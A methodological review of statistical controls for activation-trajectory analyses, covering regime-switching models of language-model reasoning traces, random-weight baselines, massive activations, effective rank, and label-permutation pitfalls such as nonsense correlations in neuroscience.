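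This is the study's best evidence that training on adjacency did not create the difference between the two kinds of model. The adjacency objective did inflate persistence in some cases, such as base Qwen-14B on GSM8K, where persistence fell from 0.74 to 0.50 after retraining on the new pairs. The new pairs also introduce a bias toward features that stay constant throughout a trace, such as the problem's topic. Shuffling the sentences after this retraining would show how much of the remaining persistence depends on order.

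The other possible cause was the prior on regime changes, which Harrasse and colleagues describe as encouraging persistence. They varied its strength κ from 5 to 0, where 0 removes the prior. The largest changes were 0.10 in the effective number of regimes and less than 0.01 in two measures of how regimes follow one another. They do not report the change in persistence itself.

In their formula, however, κ adds the same amount to the count of every possible transition, including changes of regime. This pulls the transition probabilities towards equality and slightly lowers persistence, so the prior is not a plausible source of long runs. For example, if 800 of 1,000 steps from a regime stay in it and K is 5, a κ of 1 changes the estimated probability of staying from 0.800 to 0.797.

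### Permuting the regime labels

In another control, the state swap, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules but randomly reassigned them to the regimes, 50 times for each model, so each sentence was usually predicted with another regime's rule. Predictions got worse in every model and on every benchmark, especially in later layers.

They call this a causal intervention, but it changes only the fitted description, not the language model. It shows that the rules differ from one another, but they would also differ if the regimes were arbitrary patches of a smooth process. For example, if a smooth curve is approximated with three straight lines and the lines are then swapped, the predictions will be bad even though the curve has no breaks.

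The size of the drop is also hard to compare between models. Two labels can be arranged in only two ways, one of which is the original, so about half of the random reassignments would change nothing. Harrasse and colleagues found an effective number of about two regimes for base Qwen-1.5B on two of the benchmarks. Unless they excluded the original arrangement, these ineffective reassignments would make the drop for that model look smaller than it is.

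### A permutation null that is already Markov

The switching model assumes that regimes form a first-order Markov chain, in which the next regime depends only on the current one. If T is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities, the matrix of two-step probabilities should equal T². Harrasse and colleagues measured the difference between the two, divided it by the size of the two-step matrix, and compared the result with the value for randomly permuted regime sequences. They report that the discrepancy was clearly smaller for reasoning models than for the permuted sequences, while results for base models were more mixed.

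A permuted sequence is nearly a series of independent draws, which satisfy the same equation, so if the analyst re-estimates T after permuting, the null already has the property under test. Persistent sequences can still score better because their two-step matrices have larger norms. With five equally common regimes, a persistence of 0.8 and exits spread evenly over the other four, the norm is about 1.5, compared with 1 for independent draws, so the same sampling error is a third smaller relative to the norm. If the analyst instead keeps the original T, the permuted sequences will fail the test whenever the original data are persistent, whether or not they are Markov.

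A more suitable null would be a set of first-order chains simulated from T, with the same lengths as the real sequences, to show whether the real discrepancy is unusually large. Harrasse and colleagues also tested the assumption more directly by using BIC to compare first-order and second-order chains. BIC favored the first-order chain in the large majority of runs for reasoning models.

### Whether persistence rises

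The main results support an increase in persistence for only some of the models, although the paper's title claims persistent states. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, with the base model first and the reasoning model second. TVD is the average total variation distance between a regime's transition probabilities and uniform switching.

| Model pair | Persistence | Effective number of regimes | TVD | Persistence minus 1/(number of regimes) |
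|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.70 → 0.82 | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.78 → 0.77 | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

Persistence rises clearly in the Llama-8B pair and somewhat in the 32B pair, but barely changes in the other two. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a broader reorganisation. TVD rises in all four pairs, and they regard this as the most consistent evidence that transitions became more differentiated.

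The last column shows that total variation distance (TVD) adds almost no information to the other two measures. TVD is the sum of the amounts by which probabilities exceed the uniform value of 1/K. In a persistent regime, usually only the probability of staying exceeds 1/K, so TVD is persistence minus 1/K. This formula reproduces all eight reported values to within about 0.02. TVD therefore provides little information about which regime follows which. In the two smaller Qwen pairs, TVD rises because the reasoning models have about twice as many regimes.

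The number of regimes also complicates the comparison of persistence, since a model with more regimes has more boundaries between them. With K fixed at 5, persistence rises in all 12 comparisons, and the average for Qwen-14B rises from 0.66 to 0.81 instead of falling from 0.78 to 0.77. But fixing K biases the comparison the other way. Harrasse and colleagues prove that when K exceeds the true number of regimes, the model can split one regime into identical copies without changing the likelihood. Suppose a regime fills 40 per cent of the trace and has a 0.8 probability of continuing. If two copies share it and alternate at random, measured persistence falls by 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.16. Five regimes may be too many for base Qwen-14B, which had an effective number of about three when K was chosen by BIC.

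The Llama and 32B pairs are therefore the fairest comparisons, because their base and reasoning models have similar numbers of regimes. Persistence rises in both pairs. Harrasse and colleagues also controlled for accuracy by using only GSM8K problems that both models in a pair solved. With K fixed at 5, persistence rose from 0.56 to 0.69 in Qwen-1.5B and from 0.71 to 0.90 in Qwen-14B, so differences in accuracy alone do not explain the increase at that K.

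However, when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B themselves on 100,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, persistence fell during training. They suggest that longer training or updating all the weights may be necessary. They also suggest that persistence arises because reinforcement learning rewards whole solutions and so favours staying with one strategy. That mechanism could affect the three distilled models only indirectly, because they learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

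### A surrogate with smooth paths and no regimes

A test for regimes needs surrogates that are as smooth as the real traces but follow a single rule throughout. Phase randomisation is unsuitable because traces are short and drift from the statement of a problem to its answer. The analyst could instead simulate new traces:

1. Reduce the raw activation vectors to a few dozen PCA axes.
2. Subtract the average path from the start of a trace to its end, and fit one linear rule to what remains.
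3. Simulate traces with the recorded lengths and starting points, drawing whole noise vectors from the errors of that rule, and add back the average path.
4. Train a new CEBRA encoder on each simulated dataset, choose K with BIC, and recompute persistence and the gain over a single linear rule.
5. Do this separately for the base and reasoning models, and compare the real difference between them with the simulated differences.

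The simulation has to start from the raw activations because CEBRA is non-linear. A process that follows one linear rule in the activations can become non-linear when the encoder maps it onto a sphere, and several regimes may then predict it slightly better than one. The observed gains of 0.035 to 0.116 are small enough that this effect could matter.

If the surrogates matched the persistence and gains in the real data, smoothness and drift would be enough to explain both. If the real gains were larger, one linear rule could not fully explain the data, but the process could still be smooth and non-linear rather than a set of discrete regimes.

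### Transferring the dynamics to base models

Harrasse and colleagues also tested whether they could use a reasoning model's switching model to change its base model's behaviour. Every 20 tokens, they passed the base model's activation vector through the reasoning model's encoder and found the nearest regime. They then pushed the vector towards the most likely next regime. They used only problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts.

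With the pushes, Qwen-1.5B solved 60 per cent of its hard GSM8K problems in at least one of eight new attempts, and Llama-8B solved 46 per cent. In the four other settings, the figure ranged from 22 to 33 per cent. Unlike the state swap, this experiment acts on the language model itself.

But the baseline is zero because of how the problems were selected. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts has a 43 per cent chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight new attempts. Giving the unsteered model eight new attempts would show how much of the improvement is due to this kind of luck.

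The pushes also provide little evidence about switching. When persistence is around 0.8, the most likely next regime is usually the current one, so most pushes favor staying in it. Random pushes of the same size would test whether the direction matters, and pushes from a switching model fitted to shuffled sentences would test whether the order of the regimes matters.

A second experiment tested prediction without steering. For each pair of base and reasoning models, a switching model fitted to one model's traces predicted the other's traces less well than the other's own switching model did. R² fell by 25 per cent on average when the base model's switching model predicted reasoning traces, and by 17 per cent when the reasoning model's switching model predicted base traces. This is evidence that the two models' dynamics differ but overlap, whether or not those dynamics consist of regimes.

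### A switching model with PCA

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, had fitted a similar switching model without a learned encoder. They recorded the final-layer activations at the end of each sentence in eight language models and projected them onto 40 PCA axes, which captured about half the variance. Unlike CEBRA, PCA is not trained to place neighbouring sentences close together. A model with four regimes reached an R² of 0.68 on held-out traces, compared with 0.51 for a single linear rule.

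Carson and Reisizadeh added regimes because the errors of the single rule formed several clusters. Those clusters could have simpler causes. The data combine eight language models, each of which may have its own typical step size. Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded steps below a minimum length, which can leave a gap between positive and negative steps along an axis. Checking whether the regimes correspond to different language models would test the first explanation.

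The paper reports no shuffled or surrogate control. Its prediction formula uses only the sentences up to the current one, but the algorithm it names for inferring the regime normally uses later sentences as well. If it did so here, part of the gain could come from those later sentences. Refitting the model to shuffled traces would reveal this, because a gain from that source would persist.

When Harrasse and colleagues replaced CEBRA with PCA, persistence fell markedly and the traces broke into many short runs, although they report that the difference between base and reasoning models remained. The level of persistence therefore depends partly on the embedding. CEBRA may amplify smoothness, or PCA may keep fast-changing features that hide real regimes.

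Gupta and Kumar reached the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*. They fitted switching linear models to 997 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on mathematics problems. The normalised mutual information between the fitted states and the phases of reasoning was at most 0.005, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The states instead tracked position in the trace and token type.

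Harrasse and colleagues found a much closer match between regimes and sentence roles, which another language model had labelled. In the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B, for example, one regime contained 78 per cent of the sentences that managed uncertainty and 68 per cent of those that checked earlier work. The two studies used different layers and embeddings, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The language model could switch between states that the chosen phases do not describe, so a poor match with those phases does not prove Gupta and Kumar's conclusion that reasoning is continuous. But a switching model would produce states that track position if it divided a smooth drift from problem to answer into patches.

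## Networks with random weights as a baseline

A random-weight baseline keeps the architecture, the inputs and the whole analysis the same, including the fitting of the PCA axes, but removes everything the network learned. Structure that appears in both the trained and the random-weight network is therefore not evidence of learning. One example is the smooth layer paths that Pandey and colleagues found in untrained models. The drop in curvature that Hosseini and Fedorenko measured in GPT2-XL appears only in the trained network.

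### Choosing the random network

An analyst can make the random network in several ways, and each tests something different.

| Random network | What it keeps besides the architecture | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 checkpoint, saved before the first training update | The scale of the starting weights and the particular starting values | All learning |
| Fresh initialisation | The scale of the starting weights, if the settings match | All learning and the particular starting values |
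| Random layers with trained token embeddings | Learned similarities between tokens | Learning in the layers |
| Trained weights shuffled within each matrix | The distribution of trained weight values | The arrangement of those values |

A step-0 checkpoint suits questions about particular units, because each unit of the trained model can be compared with the same unit before training. But it is only one random draw, so fresh initialisations suit summary statistics better, since the analyst can generate as many as needed. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) applies both ideas to Pythia-1B, a language model with public starting weights. Re-initialisation returns chosen layers to their original starting weights, and re-randomisation gives them new random ones.

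A transformer first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Trained embeddings place words with related meanings close together, and random layers can preserve some of that similarity. If the embeddings are also random, the vectors for different tokens are unrelated.

The scale of the weights also matters, even for statistics that ignore the overall size of the activations. Suppose a token embedding has length 1 and each of 32 random updates has length a. The embedding then accounts for about 1/(1 + 32a²) of the final squared length, which is 76 per cent when a is 0.1 and 3 per cent when a is 1. Training can change the relative size of the updates, so an analyst who wants to isolate the effect of their directions should match the random network's update sizes to the trained network's, layer by layer.

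With only three untrained copies, or seeds, p cannot fall below 1/4. Running more prompts through one copy doesn't lower this limit, because every prompt uses the same weights. The p-value is also less informative than the size of the difference, since few people would expect a working model to be indistinguishable from an untrained one.

### Random recurrent networks and motor cortex

Recordings from hundreds of neurons often vary in only a few dimensions, which researchers have taken as a sign that the brain's wiring has a special organisation. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, tested whether random wiring could produce the same result. Their model is

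dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(hⱼ) + fᵢ,

where hᵢ is the input current to neuron i, φ is an S-shaped function that converts current into a firing rate, and fᵢ is a constant external input. The connection weights Jᵢⱼ are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance g²/N, for N neurons. Without external input, the activity dies out if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1. The external inputs are also random, with standard deviation I, and a strong enough input suppresses the chaos.

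Zhao and colleagues measure dimensionality with the participation ratio, (Σλₖ)²/Σλₖ², where λₖ is the variance along PCA axis k. It equals 5 if five axes share the variance equally, and less if one of them dominates. (They divide it by N, but the plain count is easier to compare with a recording.)

A short recording limits this number whatever the wiring. Neighbouring moments resemble each other, so a recording of length T contains only about T/τ independent samples, where τ is the autocorrelation time. Zhao and colleagues define τ as the area under the squared autocorrelation function. When T is much longer than τ, their formula for the measured dimensionality D rearranges to

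1/D ≈ 1/D∞ + τ/T,

where D∞ is the dimensionality in an endless recording. Autocorrelation in cortex often lasts about 100 milliseconds and a reach lasts about a second, so T/τ is about 10.

| Dimensionality in an endless recording | Measured when T/τ = 10 | Measured when T/τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 28.6 |
| 400 | 9.8 | 80.0 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 100.0 |

Raising D∞ from 40 to 400 changes the measured dimensionality by less than two in a recording of one reach. A recording ten times as long would separate the two cases clearly, but only if the monkey's behaviour stayed the same throughout.

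Zhao and colleagues compared a random network of 800 neurons with published dimensionalities from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions. For recordings longer than τ, the network produced dimensionalities as low as the measured ones. However, the dimensionalities it could produce covered a range of only about three and differed little from the prediction for independent neurons. Phase-randomised surrogates with independent phases would therefore give a similar value without a network.

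The model did not match the data for recordings shorter than τ. Zhao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to single-neuron details that the model left out, which is plausible but untested. They also advise caution about the agreement at longer times, because the theory is least reliable when strong inputs have almost suppressed the chaos.

The random network matches a monkey's motor cortex less closely than an untrained copy matches a language model. No one can record from an untrained motor cortex, so the random network doesn't share the cortex's cell types or anatomy. The result shows that low dimensionality does not require specially organised wiring, but it doesn't show that motor cortex is wired at random. It also doesn't test whether such a network would reproduce the shared rotations that Churchland and colleagues found.

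Zhao and colleagues propose four further measurements for which the random network makes definite predictions:

- **Dimensionality and input strength.** As the external input gets stronger, the long-run dimensionality of the fluctuations should rise to about 50 per cent above its value without input, then fall.
- **Average responses in two contexts.** These should remain almost as similar as the inputs that caused them. This tests assumptions about single neurons more than assumptions about wiring.
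- **Directions of the fluctuations in two contexts.** These should diverge as the inputs get stronger, even if the two inputs have a correlation of about 0.95.
- **Dimensionality across many contexts.** The dimensionality of the average responses should follow the formula above, with the number of contexts in place of T/τ.

The third looks the most useful because it depends on the correlations between neurons. Zhao and colleagues measure it with Tr(Σ₁Σ₂)/√(Tr Σ₁² · Tr Σ₂²), where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices across neurons in the two contexts. The value is 1 if the matrices have the same shape and orientation, and 0 if the fluctuations share no directions. They suggest stimulating neurons with light so that the experimenter controls how similar the two inputs are.

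They also compared the fourth prediction with recordings from prefrontal cortex and found values close to those of the random network. The agreement depends on counting each block of the task as two contexts. The published data also include the number of PCA axes needed to explain 80 per cent of the variance, which can differ from the participation ratio.

### A lattice with and without training

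*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) compared a pattern across transformer layers with this baseline. The paper plotted each of the 2,560 residual-stream units in the language model Qwen 3.5-4B as a line across the layers, overlaying twenty prompts. The lines formed a banded lattice of diamonds that widened with depth and looked the same for every prompt.

Randomly initialised versions of two language models, a vision model and an audio model also produced the lattice. It was symmetric and uniform in these versions, but had a pinched shape, asymmetric bands and uneven density in the trained ones.

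A random walk would produce this widening, since its values are four times as widely spread after 32 updates as after 2. The similarity between prompts is also unsurprising, because the spread of 2,560 unrelated Gaussian values varies by only about 1.4 per cent from one set to another. Nalagatla and colleagues point out that no individual unit follows the lattice, which they treat as an effect of overlaying many weakly related lines.

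The lattice also appears in the random models, so its presence is not evidence of learning. The evidence that training changes the lattice's shape comes from inspecting the plots by eye. An analyst could test this claim by calculating the skewness of the values at each layer and comparing it across many random seeds.

Nalagatla and colleagues did measure something related, which was how well single units reveal concepts such as animals or colours. They scored each unit by how well its sign, positive or negative, separated a concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary, with 0.5 meaning no separation and 1 perfect separation. The average score was 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in copies with random weights, made with a single seed. At their threshold of 0.75, they found none of the 175 concepts in two of the random copies and 11 in the third, a copy of Mistral 7B.

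The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers. But each score is for the best unit, so chance alone can raise it above 0.5. With 50 words per concept and 2,560 units with random signs, the best unit would score about 0.63. Chance is therefore enough to explain the scores of 0.60 and 0.61 in the first two random models, but the 0.68 in the random Mistral model might need another explanation.

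### One component with most of the variance

Even a very large departure from the baseline can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ran PCA on about 65,700 activation vectors from each layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and from three untrained copies.

| Point in the network | First component, trained | First component, untrained |
|---|---|---|
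| Token embeddings | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| After the final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The untrained value probably reflects how often common tokens occur. If every token has its own random direction, the variance along that direction is roughly the token's share of the text. In English prose, the most common tokens each make up around 5 per cent.

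At layer 3, the first component holds about 20 times as much of the variance in the trained model as in the network with random weights. Massive activations cause this difference, so it isn't evidence that the model has compressed its computation into one dimension. According to Delisle and Tan, early layers write these extreme values to create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of the input.

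A few extreme values are enough to make the first component dominate, because variance depends on squared distances. Suppose a fraction q of the tokens are displaced by a distance M in one direction, and the remaining variance of the activations is V. The displaced tokens add q(1 − q)M² to the variance along that direction. If one token in 75 is displaced, M needs to be only about 31 times √V for the first component to hold 92.7 per cent of the total. The other 74 tokens could have a complex arrangement but still look like a single dot in the plot.

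The share also depends on how long the analyst makes each passage. If every passage contains the same number of displaced tokens, they make up a smaller fraction of a longer passage. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured a share of 87.6 per cent with 128-token passages. The formula then predicts about 64 per cent for 512 tokens and 31 per cent for 2,049, close to the 66.6 and 33.0 per cent they measured. The weights were the same in all three cases, so passage length alone can change the gap from the baseline by a factor of more than two.

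Removing the first token of each passage fixes the problem in only some models. The next table gives the first component's share in a middle layer for passages of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Removing special tokens as well lowered the share to 14.9 per cent in Gemma. It made no further difference in Pythia and Qwen, so massive activations must also occur on other tokens in those models.

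An alternative is to remove the first component and analyse the rest. At layer 3 of Pythia-160M, the second component holds 0.81 per cent of the total variance, or about 11 per cent of what remains after removing the first. That 11 per cent is two to three times the first component's share in the untrained network, compared with the original 20-fold gap. Normalising each token's vector to a common length also helps, as the last row of the layer table suggests, because it stops a few very long vectors from dominating.

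The component contributes to the model's predictions. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value in GPT-2 with its overall average, the loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. Replacing it with the average for the same token position raised the loss only to 3.933, so most of the component's contribution depends on position rather than on the text. In Pythia-160M, the same two replacements raised the loss from 3.98 to 4.20 and 4.05 respectively, so position accounts for less of the component's role there.

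The size of massive activations and the units where they appear also depend on training. According to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), they grow quickly in the early and late layers of Pythia models during the first 60,000 steps and then decline, so the gap between a trained and an untrained model can depend on the checkpoint. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different seeds share none of their top three units for massive activations. It is therefore useful to add a second model trained with a different seed to the random baseline, to see which learned features depend on the seed.

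### Effective rank in OLMo before and after training

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) uses the step-0 checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B as its null model and compares it with two later checkpoints. It measures how small disturbances pass through the layers by computing each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in the layer's output for any tiny change in its input. The product of these matrices is the Jacobian of the whole network.

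They summarised that matrix by its effective rank, exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ²/Σσⱼ². The σₖ are the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions. The effective rank is 4,096 if the matrix scales all 4,096 directions equally, and 1 if it shrinks all but one of them to zero.

| Checkpoint and layers | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| Step 0, last layer only | about 4,006 |
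| Step 0, all layers | about 326 |
| Step 1.41 million, all layers | about 42 |

Fernando and Guitchounts describe the trained network's effective rank as two orders of magnitude below its value at initialisation, and conclude that the architecture does not cause the collapse. But they compare the whole trained network with only the last layer of the untrained one. Across the whole network, training reduced effective rank by a factor of about eight. At step 0, before any training, measuring all the layers instead of one already gives a value 12 times lower. Architecture and depth therefore account for much of the collapse, and training deepens it.

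A large fall in effective rank can also come from a much smaller proportional change in the spread of the singular values. If the logarithms of the singular values are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective rank is approximately 4,096 exp(−2s²). A fall from 326 to 42 then requires s to rise by about a third, from about 1.12 to 1.51.

Effective rank describes how the network responds to small disturbances around its current state, whereas PCA describes how the states themselves are spread out. A low effective rank therefore doesn't mean that the activation trajectory is low-dimensional. A network could damp most small disturbances and still move between widely separated states.

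Fernando and Guitchounts also used the untrained model (step 0) to separate learned from unlearned structure in groups of units with correlated activations. At step 0, these groups explained more of the Jacobians than random groups of the same size in all 32 layers, so the architecture alone can produce that result. Units that connected several groups had unusual amplification in none of the layers at step 0, but in 14 after 471,000 steps and in 24 after 1.41 million, so this effect is a better candidate for something the model learned.

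A comparison with the starting weights is more persuasive when a theory predicts the change in advance. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. A model that tracked each process separately would need 10 dimensions to hold 95 per cent of the variance in its activations, compared with 135 for a model that tracked every combination. During training, the number fell to about 10. Larger models with room for all the combinations gave similar results. Massive activations could also have lowered the dimensionality, but they would not be expected to bring it to 10 in particular. Linear regression also recovered the predicted geometry of each process from the activations.

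### Useful information in random networks

Structure that also appears in a random network can still be useful. Reservoir computing relies on such structure. Engineers leave the random weights of a recurrent network fixed and train only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's activations.

A simple reservoir with 1,000 units shows how it works. At each step, the network rotates its state in a fixed random way, shrinks it by a factor of 0.9 and adds the new input along a fixed direction u:

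xₜ = 0.9 Q xₜ₋₁ + u sₜ,

where Q is the random rotation and sₜ is the input. The input from ten steps ago is still present, shrunk to 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and now lies along Q¹⁰u. In 1,000 dimensions, the directions for different delays are nearly perpendicular. If the inputs are independent random numbers, projecting the state onto Q¹⁰u recovers the input from ten steps ago with a correlation of about 0.98. The recurrent network has learned nothing, yet its trajectory contains a usable memory.

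Untrained networks can also pass information on without improving it. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) tested untrained vision transformers on a biological imaging benchmark and measured recall at several depths. Recall was 0.20 at depth 0 and 0.19 at the final layer, so the random layers barely changed it. A trained readout or later trained layers could use the preserved information.

A trajectory in a trained language model can therefore match the random baseline and still affect the model's output. Similar inputs may produce similar paths simply because the architecture preserves their similarity, and the model may have learned to rely on that similarity. A match with the baseline shows that learning isn't needed to explain the path, but doesn't show that the output is independent of it.

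A difference from random weights shows that training changed the activations, but not that the network uses the change. Nalagatla and colleagues tested use separately by flipping the signs of a concept's units while the model was running. In trained Mistral 7B, this lowered the output scores for words about numbers, colours, food and countries by 5.1 to 7.2, compared with 1.1 to 3.9 when they flipped the same number of random units. The trained model's signs also identified animal words, but flipping them lowered those words' scores by 1.9, little more than the 1.2 for random units.

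## Permuted labels, and why slowly changing labels defeat them

Researchers often colour a trajectory plot by a label, such as a prompt's topic or an animal's choice. If the colours fall in different regions, or the average paths for two labels diverge, the activations appear to encode the label. A label permutation tests this by reassigning the labels at random and repeating the analysis on the same activations, as Pandey and colleagues did with random word categories.

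The null hypothesis is that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that, given the activations, every reassignment the permutation can produce was as likely as the real one. Any difference between the labelled groups can cause a rejection, including prompt length, which Pandey and colleagues did not control. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length removes that explanation.

### Refitting an embedding that uses the labels

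An embedding fitted with labels can separate pure noise into clusters. Suppose 20 prompts, ten per label, each have an average activation vector of 1,000 independent Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two group means is then about √(1000 × 2/10), or 14.1. Along the axis that joins the means, the prompts form two clusters about 14 units apart, each with a standard deviation of about 1, even though the labels are unrelated to the activations.

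If the analyst keeps this axis and permutes the labels, each new group mixes prompts from both clusters. Almost no permutation gives a gap near 14.1, so the p-value is tiny. If the analyst instead finds a new axis for each permutation, every gap is close to 14.1, and the result is correctly non-significant. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* warns that double dipping distorts descriptive statistics as well as tests, and here the plot is misleading even without a p-value.

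The same applies to PCA on label averages, and to CEBRA when behavioural labels determine which points count as similar. PCA on the individual activation vectors ignores the labels, so one fit is enough for all permutations.

### Twenty prompts of fifty tokens

Now suppose that each of the 20 prompts has 50 tokens and one label, which gives 1,000 labelled points. Tokens from the same prompt share a topic, a style and much of their context, so their activations are alike. Let ρ be the share of the variance along some axis that comes from differences between prompts. If the labels are irrelevant, the variance of the difference between the two label means is

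(4/1000) × (1 + 49ρ),

in units of the total variance. Permuting all 1,000 token labels reproduces only the first factor, which would be correct if the tokens were independent. When ρ is 0.2, the true variance is 10.8 times larger, so the 1,000 tokens are worth about 93 independent ones. The table gives approximate false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.05 for Gaussian values.

| Share of variance between prompts (ρ) | Permuting 1,000 token labels | Permuting 20 prompt labels |
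|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 16% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 5% |

Longer prompts make the error worse. With 500 tokens per prompt and ρ = 0.2, permuting token labels gives a false positive about 85 per cent of the time. The extra tokens shrink the permuted differences, but there are still only 20 prompts.

Permuting the prompt labels moves whole trajectories between groups, so it preserves the similarity between tokens within each trajectory. With ten prompts in each group, there are 184,756 possible label assignments, which is plenty. With three in each group, there are only 20, and because swapping the two labels gives the same absolute difference, a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.1.

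Prompts may be related to each other. If the 20 prompts are four paraphrases of each of five texts, and all paraphrases of a text share its label, the analyst has to permute the labels of the five texts. With two texts in one group and three in the other, there are only ten assignments, so p again cannot fall below 0.1.

### Labels that change along the path

Some labels change within a trajectory, such as the speaker in a dialogue, the stage of a solution or the reward an animal expects. Permuting labels across trajectories then means moving a whole sequence of labels for each one. An analyst with a single long recording may be tempted to shuffle the labels of its individual steps instead.

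Suppose a high-dimensional random walk has 1,000 steps, and an unrelated label switches once, from A to B, after step 400. The walk's first PCA axis follows half a cosine wave, and its correlation with the label is 0.87 in absolute value. Shuffling the 1,000 labels gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the real value appears to be more than 27 standard deviations from chance. This is misleading because shuffling breaks the two long runs of labels into hundreds of short ones, which cannot correlate strongly with a smooth path.

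If the experimenter chose the switch point at random between steps 250 and 750, the analyst can run a valid test by drawing new switch points from the same range and recomputing the correlation for each. The labels with redrawn switch points give correlations between 0.74 and 0.90, and about 40 per cent of these are at least as high as the real label's correlation, so p is about 0.4.

The statistician Udny Yule named the problem "nonsense correlation" in 1926. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, recalls Yule's example of a correlation between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. A recent parody, described in The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, reported that 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

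### Unrelated neurons that seemed to encode action values

The same error may have affected a large literature on the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from rewards. Many studies had reported striatal neurons that encode an action value, the reward an animal expects from one particular action. In the standard model, the value Q of the chosen action changes after each trial by

Q(t + 1) = Q(t) + α[R(t) − Q(t)],

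where R is the reward and α is the learning rate. The value of the other action stays the same. Because each value averages over past rewards, it changes slowly.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed random walks and paired them with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. They regressed each neuron's spike counts on the values of two actions. Following common practice, they counted a neuron as encoding an action value if exactly one of the two coefficients was significant. This method selected 42 per cent of the random-walk neurons. It selected the same percentage of simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so the fraction selected could not be used to distinguish the two cases.

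Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein got similar results when they paired real neurons with unrelated action values. The table's last column shows a stricter analysis that repeated each type of block and excluded neurons that fired differently in identical blocks.

| Neurons | Standard regression (about 9.5% expected by chance) | Excluding drifting neurons (2% expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated random walks | 42% | 18% |
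| Monkey motor cortex | 36% | 12% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% | 5% |
| Rat basal ganglia | 43% | 9% |

Doubling the number of blocks did not help. For random walks, false positives should become more common in longer sessions, for much the same reason that longer prompts made token permutation worse.

An earlier study tried to correct for drift by shuffling each neuron's spike counts within blocks of trials. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that this shuffle still produced spurious action-value neurons in all four datasets. The shuffle keeps each block's average spike count but removes any drift within the block. Action values also change gradually within a block as the animal learns, so a drifting neuron can track them by chance in a way its shuffled copies can't. Adding the previous three spike counts or a linear trend to the regression also failed.

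### Their two remedies

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose comparing each neuron's activity with action values from other sessions. A neuron passes only if its activity follows the values from its own session unusually well. This session permutation keeps the slow changes in both the activity and the labels. In the simulations, it selected about 10 per cent of random-walk neurons, as expected by chance. It also lost some power, finding 29 per cent of the real action-value neurons instead of 42.

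They then applied session permutation to published recordings of 214 neurons from the rat basal ganglia, treating each neuron's activity in each of three task phases as a separate case, for 642 cases in total. At a threshold of 0.01, the standard regression selected 32 per cent of cases. Session permutation selected 3.6 per cent, or about 23 cases, compared with 13 expected by chance. The small excess is weak evidence, because each neuron appears three times and neurons from the same session share the same labels. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that the claim of action values in the striatum needs new experiments and analyses, not that it is false.

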